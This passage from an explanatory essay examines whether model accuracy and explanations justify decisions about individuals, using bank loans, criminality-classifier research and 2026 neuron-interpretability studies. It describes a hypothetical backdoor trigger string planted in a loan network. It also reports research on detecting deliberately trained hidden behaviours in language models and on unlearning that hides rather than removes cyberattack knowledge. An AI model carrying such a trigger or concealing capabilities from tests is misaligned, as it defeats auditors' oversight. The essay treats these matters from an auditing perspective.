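Whichever problem comes second causes the refusal at the first bank, while whichever comes first causes it at the stricter bank. Each problem comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each gets an equal share at both banks. Tom therefore gets the same explanation from both, even though they would treat him differently if he paid off his debt. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves.

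The bank could answer Tom's question more reliably by rerunning the model with a low figure for his debt, but this shows only the effects of changes that someone thinks to try.

Oh defends approximate explanations on the grounds that they can suggest ideas for scientists to test. OpenAI and Google researchers did something similar with a network that tells frying pans from woks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, a map of what the network responded to suggested that it treated noodles as a sign of a wok. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of pictures, they fooled the network 45% of the time.

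But people can also misread what they find. Wu and Zhang looked for the parts of the face that best separated their two groups. They reported that the criminals' upper lips curved about a fifth more, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about a fifth smaller, and their eyes were slightly closer together. They presented these as features of criminals' faces, but two of the three involve the mouth, which changes with expression. Those two differences could equally have arisen because the men in the two sets of photographs posed differently.

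### What auditors gain from access to a model's internals

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't examine an AI system rigorously if they can only give it inputs and read its outputs. With access to the system's weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. They can also train a copy further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary tests don't reveal.

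For example, suppose a dishonest developer trains the bank's network to approve any application that contains a particular string of eight letters. None of the old loans contains the string, so the network's accuracy, calibration and profit on them would look normal. Random testing would be unlikely to find it either. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who put a different random one into each of a million applications would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one.

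In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that people had deliberately trained into language models. They did this by comparing each neuron, a small unit of the network that computes one number, with the same neuron in the model before this extra training. This method requires both versions of the model, so a bank that buys a network from a vendor would need the vendor's cooperation.

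Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a language model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. After this training, a model gives fewer correct answers in tests, so it appears to have forgotten. But most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the test scores could therefore badly underestimate the risk that others will recover it.

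Inspection does not always work better than ordinary measurement. In the same research, individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Can people now read individual neurons?

Inspection can add more when people can understand more of the network. For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to start because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. There was also doubt about whether the neurons people could interpret mattered much to performance. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reported that when DeepMind researchers deleted such neurons from image-recognition networks, performance changed little.

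Several teams challenged the older view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can trace a language model's computations through its neurons in about as few parts as with the more elaborate tools they had developed to replace neurons.

In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire counted the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activity separately. They estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main function and about 7% had two related functions. They did not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

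These figures depend on how broadly one defines a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The change since 2023 is also smaller than it may look. That year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. If one accepts the definition, the sample is large enough to put the true share within about four percentage points of that figure.

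Two papers in November supported parts of this view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity. This paper also came from Goodfire, and Cammarata was a co-author, so it is not independent evidence.

The other came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. It contributes the name John in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

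Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and did not change the overall picture much. Nanda also worries that people can't guarantee they have fully described what a neuron does, because it may have a different effect in combination with others. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a dangerous combination could involve many more than two. The blogger thezvi reviewed the wider reaction in *I Can See Everything* and concluded that the work was important but did not show that interpretability would soon be solved.

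Being able to read even part of a model could help a bank. Suppose a reviewer examines a network that reads applicants' transactions and finds a neuron that responds to payments at maternity shops. The reviewer could remove those payments from a sample of applications and score them again. If the predicted risks fell, the bank would have found possible discrimination that nobody had thought to test for. The reviewer would depend less on chance remarks from loan officers.

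The reviewer would still need the second set of scores, because finding the neuron doesn't show how much it affects decisions. The 2026 studies covered language and image models, so a network trained on bank transactions may be harder or easier to interpret.

### From good results to a decision about one person

Wu and Zhang themselves explained one reason why a good test result may say little about an individual. Suppose their classifier worked as well on the whole population as in their test. It would flag 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, so the chance that a flagged man is a criminal would be

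(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

In a group of 100,000 men, the classifier would flag about 320 who were criminals and 6,975 who were not. The researchers gave this calculation to calm people who feared their work, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of it.

A bank can avoid this mistake by using calibrated risks, but a calibrated risk still depends on which facts the model includes. Suppose 300 borrowers have the same debt and payment history as Priya, and 45 of them default, so the three-number model correctly gives each a risk of 15%. A second model also uses time in the current job. It gives 10% to the 200 who have held their job for years, of whom 20 default, and 25% to the 100 who started recently, of whom 25 default. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but if Priya has just changed jobs, she gets a loan only under the first.

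The second model is more informative, but a third that used still more facts might move her back below the threshold. The bank can measure which model predicts better across all its borrowers, but not Priya's own risk, because she will either repay or default only once.

Ferrario and colleagues similarly say that reliability belongs to a process and not to any single use of it. They add that performance measures need known outcomes, so a decision-maker can't use them to tell whether to trust the output in the case at hand.

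One could reply that every decision under uncertainty has this problem. A loan officer who turns down someone with three missed payments is also generalising from other people. If the bank has to decide today, it will make fewer mistakes by following its most accurate method than by ignoring it. This reply is convincing for most loans, because the bank is deciding whether to risk its money and isn't accusing anyone.

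How much a model's good performance can justify depends on what the decision does to the person, and it justifies much less when the decision blames someone. In a well-known example from legal philosophy, 1,000 people attend a show but only ten bought tickets. A person picked at random has a 99% chance of having sneaked in, but most people would think it unfair to fine that person without further evidence. The figure would be the same if the organisers had picked one of the ten who paid. By contrast, few patients would object if a doctor ordered a further scan because of a 99% risk of cancer.

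A bank may have the wrong facts about a loan applicant. Suppose three missed payments on Tom's record belong to another customer with the same name. The model gives him a risk of 65%, but with the correct record it would give him 11%, well below the bank's threshold of 20%. If such mix-ups affect one applicant in 10,000, they will hardly change any of the bank's performance measures. Tom can get the mistake corrected only if he learns that the bank counted missed payments against him and can reach someone with the power to change the decision.

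American lenders generally have to tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so an inaccurate explanation could lead Tom to check the wrong record. The bank can reduce this risk by showing him the information it used and rerunning the model after changing any figure he disputes. If the network uses thousands of transactions, he probably can't check them all. A readable model with a few inputs would help him most in that case.

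Appeals also give the bank information about refused applicants, who don't appear in its repayment records. Suppose 200 refused applicants appeal in a year and staff find wrong data in 30 cases. If the wrong data came from the same credit agency in 20 of them, the reviewer should check that agency's other records, including those of applicants who didn't appeal.
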